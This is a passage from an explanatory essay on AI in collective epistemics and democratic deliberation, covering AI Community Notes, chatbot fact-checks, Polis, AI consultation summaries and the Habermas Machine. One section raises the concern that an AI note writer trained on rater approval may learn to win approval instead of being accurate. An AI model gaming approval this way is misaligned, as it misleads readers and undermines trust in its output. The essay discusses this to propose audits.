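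Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the comparison included only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a small but real advantage, with an average helpfulness score of 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes.

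R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a much larger difference. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X showed 18.0% of the notes written by AI accounts and 8.9% of those written by people. On political subjects, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. The two groups wrote about different posts, so this comparison is weaker evidence about quality than Li and Bakker's.

Half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes came from raters who thought the post did not need a note, which was the most common complaint. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Raters also still limit how quickly notes get a verdict. The AI can draft a note within minutes of a request, but most notes never got a verdict, and in R Street's data those that did typically waited about six hours, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

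All three studies measure whether people approve of AI notes, not whether the notes are true. This matters because the Community Writer is built to win approval at every step. Its developers trained one of its models on what raters had found helpful, they filter its drafts by predicted ratings, and the software deletes notes based on their early ratings. El and Zou's experiments showed that training a model for an audience's approval can make it less truthful. Winning over people who usually disagree is a harder test than pleasing one audience, but a false explanation could still pass if both sides find it plausible.

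X could check for this by having experts examine a random sample of visible notes every few months, with AI and human notes counted separately. If approval held steady while accuracy fell, the AI writer would have learned to produce notes that raters approve of, whether or not they are accurate. The check has become more urgent because a single program now writes half the visible notes and can repeat a mistake about one subject under thousands of posts. X is also mixing the two roles through Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026 and described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Grok writes the draft, and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions.

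### Asking a chatbot

Instead of waiting for a note, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed nearly 1.7 million such requests in English, made to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

The researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. The bots therefore did worse than the professionals, but only by 6.3 to 9.5 percentage points. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through the API did better and were not significantly different from the human fact-checkers. Newer models probably have different rates.

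The two bots gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts that both checked. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. A user would notice such a conflict only by asking both bots. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looks, because different models tend to make the same errors.

People also choose which chatbot to ask for fact-checks by party. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to checks they knew came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. If each party ends up with its own chatbot, the checks could recreate the division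 that the Community Notes formula tries to overcome. Unlike a Community Note, a chatbot's answer doesn't need approval from people on opposing sides, and the chatbot's owner can change it.

Wrong answers also do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues) tested AI checks of political headlines. The model was good at spotting false headlines, but its checks did not necessarily make people better at telling true from false. This was partly because people became less likely to believe true headlines that the model had wrongly marked as false. Tests of a fact-checking bot therefore need to measure how often it rejects truths as well as how often it misses falsehoods, because a bot could catch almost every falsehood simply by calling nearly everything false.

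### Forethought's proposals

Notes and chatbots deal with one claim at a time. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools that would work across everything people read. Forethought, a research organisation, includes five for "collective epistemics", meaning the ways in which a society works out what to believe:

- "Community notes for everything" would add context to misleading material anywhere on the internet.
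- Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent a work they cite.
- Reliability tracking would show how well someone's earlier statements on a subject had held up, with a warning for those with bad records.
- "Epistemic virtue evals" would test AI models for bias, sycophancy and manipulation, so that people could pick an honest one.
- Provenance tracing would show where a claim or figure came from and how solid it is.

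*Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) argues that if anyone can easily see who is trustworthy, people gain an incentive to be honest.

Developers have built parts of this, the oldest being tools for adding notes to any web page. Readers who commented on the proposal named two existing services, Hypothes.is and margin.at, and one reader was building a browser extension. Another explained that such tools stay small because people rarely install extensions, and public notes are of little use unless many readers have the same extension. Building the tools into AI assistants, as a third reader suggested, would reach more people but would also give the assistant's owner control over the tools.

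Partial tests of a model's honesty also exist. ELEPHANT, which uses both sides of a quarrel, measures one kind of sycophancy. X's daily limits for AI writers are a narrow but working example of reliability tracking, because a writer with a bad record loses most of its reach. Rhetoric highlighting and reliability tracking for public figures are still only rough proposals.

Reliability tracking would be the hardest to do fairly. A tracker can score only claims that someone can check, so a politician could protect their record by being vague. The choice of claims also affects the score. In the study of Grok and Perplexity, users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, so a tracker that counted errors found through such requests would make Republicans look worse even if both parties erred equally often. Both bots did rate a larger share of the Republican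 posts as inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had in earlier studies. A fair tracker would have to sample each person's statements at random and publish how many it checked and how many were wrong.

### Where the facts come from

All these tools depend on people who find things out and publish them. Every AI note in R Street's data contained at least one link, and the most common sources included Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and the fact-checking site Snopes. But someone who gets an answer from a model has less reason to visit the site it came from, and a site with fewer visitors has less money or fewer volunteers to produce new information.

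The clearest measurement comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study that found about a quarter fewer questions there in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access. Activity has kept falling since. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The number of monthly active authors on Community Notes fell by 8.4% in 2025, according to Indicator, though the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%. AI writers arrived only that September, so they can't explain all of the fall.

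Kallel and El Louadi note that the reasoning once found in public questions may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages, so a fall in those questions does not prove that people are learning less. Such a move is still a loss for a society that wants shared facts, because other programmers cannot find a solution in someone's private chat or correct it if it is wrong.

### The knowledge-collapse model

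Acemoglu and colleagues show how such a decline could reinforce itself. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. Each generation decides how much effort to put into learning. People learn for the sake of their own cases, but their effort also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI gives advice only about the case. People then have less reason to learn, so they add less to that shared knowledge.

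General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. If X is the stock now and E is what people's effort adds to it, the next generation inherits

X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E)),

where Σ² measures how fast the world changes. Suppose Σ² is 0.05 and the stock is 4. If effort adds 1, the stock stays at 4. If AI halves people's effort, so that it adds only 0.5, the stock falls to 3.67. With effort constant at this lower level, the decline would eventually stop at about 2.9. A collapse requires effort to keep falling. In the model it does fall further, because studying a case is less rewarding for someone who has less general knowledge to apply to it.

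Whether the stock can fall to zero depends on how strongly people's effort responds to rewards. In the model, making an effort e reduces a person's payoff by e^α/α. When α is close to 1, a small change in the reward produces a large change in effort. When the stock X is near zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(1/(2(α − 1))). If a small stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With α at 1.5, people still make half their earlier effort, and the stock recovers. With α at 1.2, they make only about 18% of it, and the stock keeps shrinking. Collapse is possible only when α is below 1.25, and in that range it becomes the only outcome once AI advice is accurate enough.

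So beyond some point, more accurate AI can leave people worse off in the long run, even though each generation is right to use it. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) sets out a drastic remedy that follows from the model. A temporary moratorium on AI agents would let the stock of collective knowledge recover, and a permanent cap would then limit the accuracy of their advice.

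In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects that the model treats all learners as identical. Robbins argues that it leaves out experienced specialists who maintain knowledge for its own sake or for their students, much as grandmothers provide for children who are not their own. These specialists would carry on even if everyone else stopped, so the stock of knowledge could never reach zero. The mathematics supports this, and Acemoglu and colleagues get a similar result when they let AI generate some knowledge without human help. But the stock could still be small. In the example above, specialists who added 0.1 in each generation would keep it at about 1.4 instead of 4.

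Kallel and El Louadi's main objection is that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves, although the prediction depends on it. The size of the cut probably differs between fields, since doctors, for example, have to complete their training however good the software is. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish the solutions. If they did so systematically, the model's central mechanism would fail. The basic model also assumes that AI only gives advice about individual cases, but AI also helps design new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention. They find that the stock still erodes unless such contributions are very large.

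The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting a collapse. It also only weakly supports a cap on accuracy, which would mean knowingly giving patients worse advice today to prevent a loss that nobody has yet measured. Kallel and El Louadi consider a cap politically infeasible and prefer better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked, the only measure that always helps in the model. For example, an assistant that has helped someone fix a rare bug could offer to post the tested solution on a public site.

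*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, compares one global AI system with several local ones, each trained on data from its own community or subject. In its model, the local systems improved learning in every environment, while replacing them with a single global system made people's beliefs less accurate on at least one question.

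## Collecting and combining the views of many people

People who agree on the facts can still want different things, so a group also has to find out what its members think. An ordinary vote covers only the options somebody wrote down beforehand. Open comments let people raise anything, but no official can read 50,000 of them. Software can help by aggregating people's votes on each other's statements (combining them into one result by a stated rule) or by using a language model to summarize the comments.

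### Voting on each other's statements

The best-known tool for voting on statements is Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012. Taiwan used it to consult the public on regulating Uber. In 2018, the German left-wing movement Aufstehen ran the largest of the conversations studied in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026). The 33,547 participants cast more than two million votes.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

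1. The organiser describes the topic and usually adds some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add short statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's.
3. The software makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills the gaps with each statement's average vote and drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
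4. It compresses the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together.
5. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
6. It scores each statement by estimating how likely a member of each group is to agree with it, and multiplying these probabilities together.

If a group cast N votes on a statement, A of them "agree", the estimate for that group is (A + 1)/(N + 2). The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and make almost no difference in a large group.

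Multiplying the estimates is a form of bridging. Suppose a conversation has one group of 800 people and another of 200, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Support among the 800 | Support among the 200 | Overall support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.285 |
| Statement B | 80% | 70% | 78% | 0.56 |

Statement A wins the plain vote, but statement B has the higher bridging score. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the score should let even one small, united group stop a statement from ranking highly. This protects the 200 from always being outvoted, but it also gives them as much influence as the 800, so they can block a change that nearly everyone else wants.

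The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, also warns that the score can vary a lot with how the software draws the groups. In the example, suppose the votes stay the same but the software splits the 800 into groups of 600 and 200. Statement A has 95% support in both groups. Statement B has the support of all 600 people in the larger group but only 40 of the 200 in the smaller one. Statement B's score drops to 1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, while statement A's is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.27, so statement A now ranks higher on both measures.

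### What the software and the organiser decide

Gelauff's study of 119 Polis conversations suggests that, in practice, the opinion groups Polis reports depend partly on how the software works. Polis reported two groups in about three quarters of the conversations. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, it changed in 42 of them, usually to a higher number. Polis updates its map as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order of the votes. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated groups are better. The software never chooses fewer than two groups, so a headline saying that the public "falls into two camps" may reflect that minimum more than people's views.

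The standard grouping method is also not designed to be fair. It groups people so that, on average, they are close to the centre of their group. A small minority has little effect on that average, so the software may merge it into a larger group. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions whether this method suits deliberation and points to alternatives that aim to represent participants fairly.

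Most people also see only some of the statements. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of those available. Polis is more likely to show statements that people already agree with. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous support is 121 times as likely to come up next as an otherwise similar one that everybody rejected. An unpopular idea therefore has little chance of reaching the people who might support it. A bug switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026, so Polis may have selected statements differently in two conversations held a year apart.

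Organisers have a lot of influence too. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of the roughly 37,000 statements that participants submitted, though the share was lower in a typical conversation. Gelauff found little sign that organisers were suppressing unpopular opinions. Participants had passed on the rejected statements more often than on similar ones that stayed, but had not disagreed with them significantly more often. Many of the rejected statements were therefore probably unclear or off topic.

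Polis also loses people's reasons. Two people may reject a carbon tax of €50 a tonne because one wants no tax and the other wants €200, and Polis records the same vote for both. An argument map keeps this information by linking each proposal to the points for and against it. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes BCause, a tool that uses AI to turn a meeting transcript into such a map. In *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, Parent (2026) also wants decisions to rest on a structured record that anyone can inspect, because people cannot see how a generative model reached its answer. Contributing to such a record probably takes more effort than tapping "agree", which may limit how many people take part.

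### A small set of statements that represents everyone

Polis can choose only among statements that somebody has submitted. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new ones. Their aim is a small set of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size. For n people and k statements, the process works like this:

1. The model reads people's answers to a survey and writes a statement that n/k of them would all rate highly. Ideally, no other statement would get a higher minimum rating from any group of that size.
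2. The model predicts how each person would rate the statement, and the software assigns it to the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings.
3. Those people drop out, and the process repeats with everyone else until there are k statements.

With 1,000 people and five statements, each statement represents 200 people. The smaller group in the earlier example could have one statement and the larger group four, and neither group could block the other's statements.

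Fish and colleagues prove that if at least n/k people would all give a statement a certain rating or better, at least one of them will be assigned a statement that they rate at least that highly. This holds for every statement that anyone could write, including ones that nobody has thought of.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it holds even if only one of the group's 200 members is well represented. It does not apply to groups smaller than n/k, so with five statements it does not protect a minority of less than 20%.

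The proof also assumes that the model always writes the best statement and predicts every rating perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was also bad at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used separate grouping software for that. With errors like these, the guarantee no longer strictly applies, and only a trial can show how well the process works.

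In the pilot, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the process produced five statements. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the second 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". This is impressive for such a divisive subject, though the samples were small. People may also notice the difference between methods. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary from another social-choice method than by one from Polis.

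A national version would exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Fish and colleagues show that the model could instead read random samples, whose size need not grow with the population. This works only if people's opinions follow some pattern, for example by varying along a few dimensions such as religious to secular. That seems a reasonable assumption for most political questions.

A set of five statements describes a disagreement but doesn't settle it. From such a set, a legislature would know the main views on abortion but not which law to pass.

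### AI summaries of public consultations

Governments more often ask for written comments and publish a summary. In Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, 11,383 people gave more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions. The government sorted the responses with several language models, had people review the results at various stages, and used the output to draft its report.

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tested two of the official summaries, one on education and one on trust, each six sentences long. Software compared the meaning of each participant's text with every sentence in the summary, and the participant's coverage was the similarity between their text and the closest sentence. For comparison, Mahajan used the comments of six randomly chosen participants as a substitute summary, and repeated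 this 2,000 times.

The official summaries had lower average coverage than the random comments, at 0.514 versus 0.565 on education and 0.533 versus 0.579 on trust. Mahajan classed people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average, which gave 16.9% on education and 15.3% on trust. These percentages mean little by themselves, since about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies at least that far below its average.

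The summaries excluded 88.1% of a group of 193 people who distrusted technology companies and oversight of AI, but none of the 503 who wrote about building public trust in AI. Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly lost dissent. The pattern is less consistent than that, because the summaries covered nearly all of the 304 people who were sceptical about AI in education, but missed half of a group of 251 who wanted transparency and regulation.

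The measure also cannot distinguish an omission from a fair generalisation. Mahajan gives the example of a comment that AI will destroy the teaching profession, which a summary might reasonably report as concern about job losses. Real comments may score well partly because they share other participants' informal style. Mahajan had no summary written entirely by people for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to AI.

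Some people seem more likely to be excluded than others. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 were excluded both times, almost three times the number expected if the two exclusions were unrelated. Very short answers had slightly lower coverage, but people's opinions may matter more to repeated exclusion than how they write, because those who reject AI will probably say so on both topics.

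*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a more controlled test, also found that AI summaries represented people with minority views less well, but the gap was smaller. Researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. Language models summarised the opinions, and another model, trained on human ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1.

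People who thought they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that software picked out as unusual scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. For a randomly chosen group the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size does not explain the larger gaps. The exact size of those gaps is uncertain because the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48.

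The people who felt they were in the minority and the people with unusual opinions were mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. An organiser who only asked people whether they felt overlooked would therefore miss many whose views were rare. The summaries also stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions, which is a concern for consultations that collect tens of thousands.

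Tests that compare arguments might be more useful than tests that compare wording. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes one for European Parliament debates. It identifies the arguments for and against each contested proposal, then checks whether the summary keeps them. A summary could use different wording without scoring lower, as long as it preserved the reasoning.

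### Landemore's case for mass deliberation

In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Hélène Landemore starts from the view that laws are legitimate only if they result from an inclusive exchange of reasons among equals. Even a perfect summary of existing opinions could only begin that exchange, because the people it describes have never had to answer each other. However, deliberation stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, which leaves out nearly everyone.

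France tried to get round this in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax. Its Great National Debate included about 10,000 local meetings with some 500,000 people, an online platform and 21 randomly selected assemblies. Landemore estimates that about 1.5% of the population took part. The platform did not let people reply to each other. The local meetings were open to anyone and attracted too many retired people, men and supporters of President Macron, and far too few of the working-class people who had started the protests.

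Landemore therefore favours random selection on a much larger scale. Many assemblies would discuss the same question and exchange members between rounds, until perhaps 10–15% of the population had taken part. She accepts that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In France, 10% would be 6.7 million people, or 67,000 assemblies of 100. Finding enough trained facilitators would be hard, so AI could run discussions, translate, check facts and group similar arguments. It could also detect when people had stopped hearing anything new, and pass promising ideas from one assembly to another.

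The proposal assumes that randomly chosen people who deliberate will reach roughly the conclusions that the whole public would. Landemore has some evidence for this. An Irish assembly supported legalising abortion by a majority of about two-thirds, as did voters in the 2018 referendum. In France, 12 of 18 regional assemblies recommended a new form of democratic governance for the green transition. But a referendum shows what people think without deliberating, and Landemore knows of no case in which several assemblies drawn from the same population considered the same question. The sociologist Dominique Schnapper objects that the outcome might change if a different person spoke first.

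Running many assemblies at once would test this objection, but the results could be misleading if one model facilitated all of them or carried ideas between them. The assemblies might then agree because of the model's influence. Organisers could avoid this by keeping some assemblies separate, with different facilitators, until they reached their conclusions.

### Why a public does not have one mind

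Combining views can also go wrong when everyone is reasonable and the count is accurate. Suppose three members of a town committee are considering a bypass. They all agree that the town should build it if it would cut traffic and the town can afford it, but not otherwise.

| | Would it cut traffic? | Can the town afford it? | Should the town build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
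| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each member's views are consistent. The majority accepts both conditions for building the road but refuses to build it, and no member of the committee holds that set of views.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, is not limited to majority voting. No rule can guarantee a consistent result if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts everyone equally and decides each proposition in the same way from people's views on that proposition alone. Kopecky and Betz give a minimal example in which everyone accepts the same arguments as valid, so the inconsistency does not come from faulty reasoning.

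Requiring more support for each statement does not necessarily make the statements consistent. If ten statements cannot all be true, and ten people each reject a different one and accept the rest, every statement has 90% support. The median Polis conversation in Gelauff's study had 128 statements, so it may be impossible for anyone to hold all of its most popular ones without contradiction.

A committee can escape the dilemma by choosing a procedure. The town builds the road if Ana, Ben and Carla vote only on the two conditions and accept what follows, but not if they vote only on the conclusion. Because this choice decides the outcome, the committee should make it openly and before anyone knows the votes.

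This is a reason to be wary of asking an AI what "the public" thinks, as if it were one person. A language model would probably write a coherent paragraph, which would require leaving out or softening one of the three majorities, and readers would not know that this had happened. An honest report on the bypass would include all three results, with a note that they conflict. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* makes the broader objection that democracy manages lasting conflicts between values, whereas an AI system has to optimise for something, such as consensus.

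### How to check the result

In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public. The resulting summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, be traceable to the evidence, be open to challenge by the people it represents, and connect clearly to decisions. Organisers can test the first four, but whether governments act on what they hear is a political matter.

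Organisers can make a summary traceable by linking each claim to the comments behind it and stating how many people made the point. Readers can then catch inventions and exaggerations. Mahajan's analysis of Canada's education summary found direct support for only three of its six sentences. It also found that another sentence reversed what the closest comments said. Those commenters wanted critical thinking to replace AI training, but the summary treated it as an addition. A language model made these classifications, so a person should check them. Organisers also need to trace from the comments to the summary, because links from the summary can't show what it left out.

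A random sample makes this manageable. A few people could read 200 randomly chosen comments without seeing the summary, list the views they find and then compare their list with the summary. If 2% of participants hold a view, the chance that none of them is in the sample is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The comparison would show whether the summary represents the people who took part. The organiser also has to put the main questions to a random sample of the population to find out whether the participants represent the country. The Yellow Vests were under-represented at France's local meetings, so even a faithful summary of those meetings would have under-represented them.

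Participants can judge whether a summary is fair to them. Mahajan's software can generate pages where people check whether their submission was represented. Organisers could also ask a random selection of participants to rate how well the summary captures their view, as Fish and colleagues did with their statements. Random selection matters here too, because an organised campaign could flood an open complaints form. Organisers could then publish the ratings separately for each opinion group, since a summary that pleases 90% of people and ignores the rest would still have a high average rating. If one group's ratings are much lower than the others', the organisers should revise the summary or publish that group's objections next to it.

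## Mediating a disagreement

A faithful summary of a disagreement does not resolve it. If the people involved have to act together, someone needs to find a position most of them can accept. Human mediators do this for small groups, and an AI mediator might do it for far larger ones, though something may be lost as the numbers grow.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, has a well-known account of what is lost. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont’s Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, describes a "trilemma" between political equality, deliberation and mass participation. Familiar institutions can achieve any two of these, but usually at the expense of the third:

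- A randomly selected assembly gives everyone the same chance of a seat and gives its members time to think, but it leaves out nearly everyone else.
- Open meetings allow many people to deliberate, but those who turn up are unrepresentative, as they were at France's local meetings in 2019.
- An election gives everyone an equal vote, but one vote among millions hardly affects the result, so most people have little reason to study the issues.

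Fishkin thinks a national "Deliberation Day" could achieve all three. The government would pay people to spend a holiday discussing public questions in small groups and questioning competing experts. Holding it online would cut the cost, and an automated moderator would run the groups. Fishkin and his colleagues have used this moderator in Tokyo. He argues that only political will is missing, but many people might still prefer to take the day off. The AI mediator that researchers have studied most closely takes much less of people's time.

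### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind named its mediator after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It is a "caucus mediator", which means that it deals with each person privately and the participants never talk to each other. In the experiments by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

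1. Each person writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by the opinion that person wrote.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and uses the result to choose what to show the group.
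5. The participants rank the statements they see, and the software counts these real rankings by the same rule.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements, which the participants rank again.
7. The participants choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. In a follow-up paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the DeepMind team attributes most of the machine's success to the simulated election in steps 3 and 4, which is missing when a chatbot simply writes one compromise.

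### Counting the rankings

A group's preferences can go round in a circle, so the machine needs a rule for choosing a winner when they do. Suppose nine people rank three statements:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Six of the nine prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. Whichever statement is chosen, a majority would have preferred another.

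The machine uses Markus Schulze's rule, which he describes in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018). It counts chains of victories as well as direct ones. For example, B loses to A directly, but B beats C and C beats A, which gives B an indirect path to A. A path has the strength of its weakest victory. Here that is C's victory over A, which has a strength of 5 because five people prefer C to A. For each pair, the rule compares the strongest path in each direction.

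| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A → B: 6 | B → C → A: 5 | A ahead |
| A and C | A → B → C: 6 | C → A: 5 | A ahead |
| B and C | B → C: 7 | C → A → B: 5 | B ahead |

A wins because it is ahead of both others. In effect, the rule overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, the five people who prefer C to A.

The rule also handles near-duplicates, which a language model produces in large numbers. Suppose the model writes A twice in slightly different words, and A's four supporters split evenly between the versions. If only first choices counted, B would win by three votes to two. Under Schulze's rule, one version of A still wins.

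An alternative, which DeepMind tried in an earlier system, is to predict how strongly each person likes each statement and add up the scores. This method requires comparing the strength of one person's feelings with another's, and people could gain influence by exaggerating theirs. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't show how strongly each person feels.

### What the 2024 trials found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The comparison with human mediators used 75 groups of six, each with one randomly chosen member acting as mediator. These mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine did modestly better than amateurs, but we can't tell from this how it would compare with a professional.

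The machine's statements were longer than the humans', averaging 126 words to 105, and length affected participants' ratings. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

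Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. People might favour whatever they have just worked on, so the researchers ran another test in which some revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Participants ranked those statements lower.

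Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

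In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided. Tessler and colleagues call this an unmediated exchange of views, but nobody could ask a question or answer an objection. The experiment therefore shows that the machine did more than expose people to other opinions, but not that it does better than a conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the method of mediation may matter more than who or what writes the statement.

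To estimate how much weight minorities had in the statements, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave them slightly more than a proportional share. But people's own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority in 20–26%. The weights also reflect only a statement's position on the question, so a statement could give the minority its full weight and still leave out its reasons.

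Most participants came from an online recruitment site. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, who met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier groups had, and division fell by a similar amount. On some questions, separate groups shifted in the same direction. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison and from 39% to 51% for making asylum easier to obtain, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

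The researchers looked for evidence that slanted statements explained these shifts and found none. However, every group in this assembly used the machine, so participants might have changed their minds just as much by discussing the questions without it.

### AI in live discussions

Later experiments have put AI into conversations between people, with mixed results. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which groups of three chatted by text for five minutes and then divided money between charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. One study compared three AI models as facilitators. The other, with 675 people, compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator.

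The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants still preferred having one, most often because they said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet participation was no more equal than before. In an exploratory analysis, the facilitators also changed some charities' shares of the donations by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the donations. This already gave them a strong reason to agree and may have left a facilitator little to add.

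These results are a warning about relying on participants' approval, the measure on which the Habermas Machine beat human mediators. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's related concern that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective, without understanding the choices its designers made about training and ranking.

AI can also intervene more lightly, by suggesting how people might word their messages. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant whose suggestions they could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy they discussed.

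### Preparing people to talk

An AI can also finish its work before the discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

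Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

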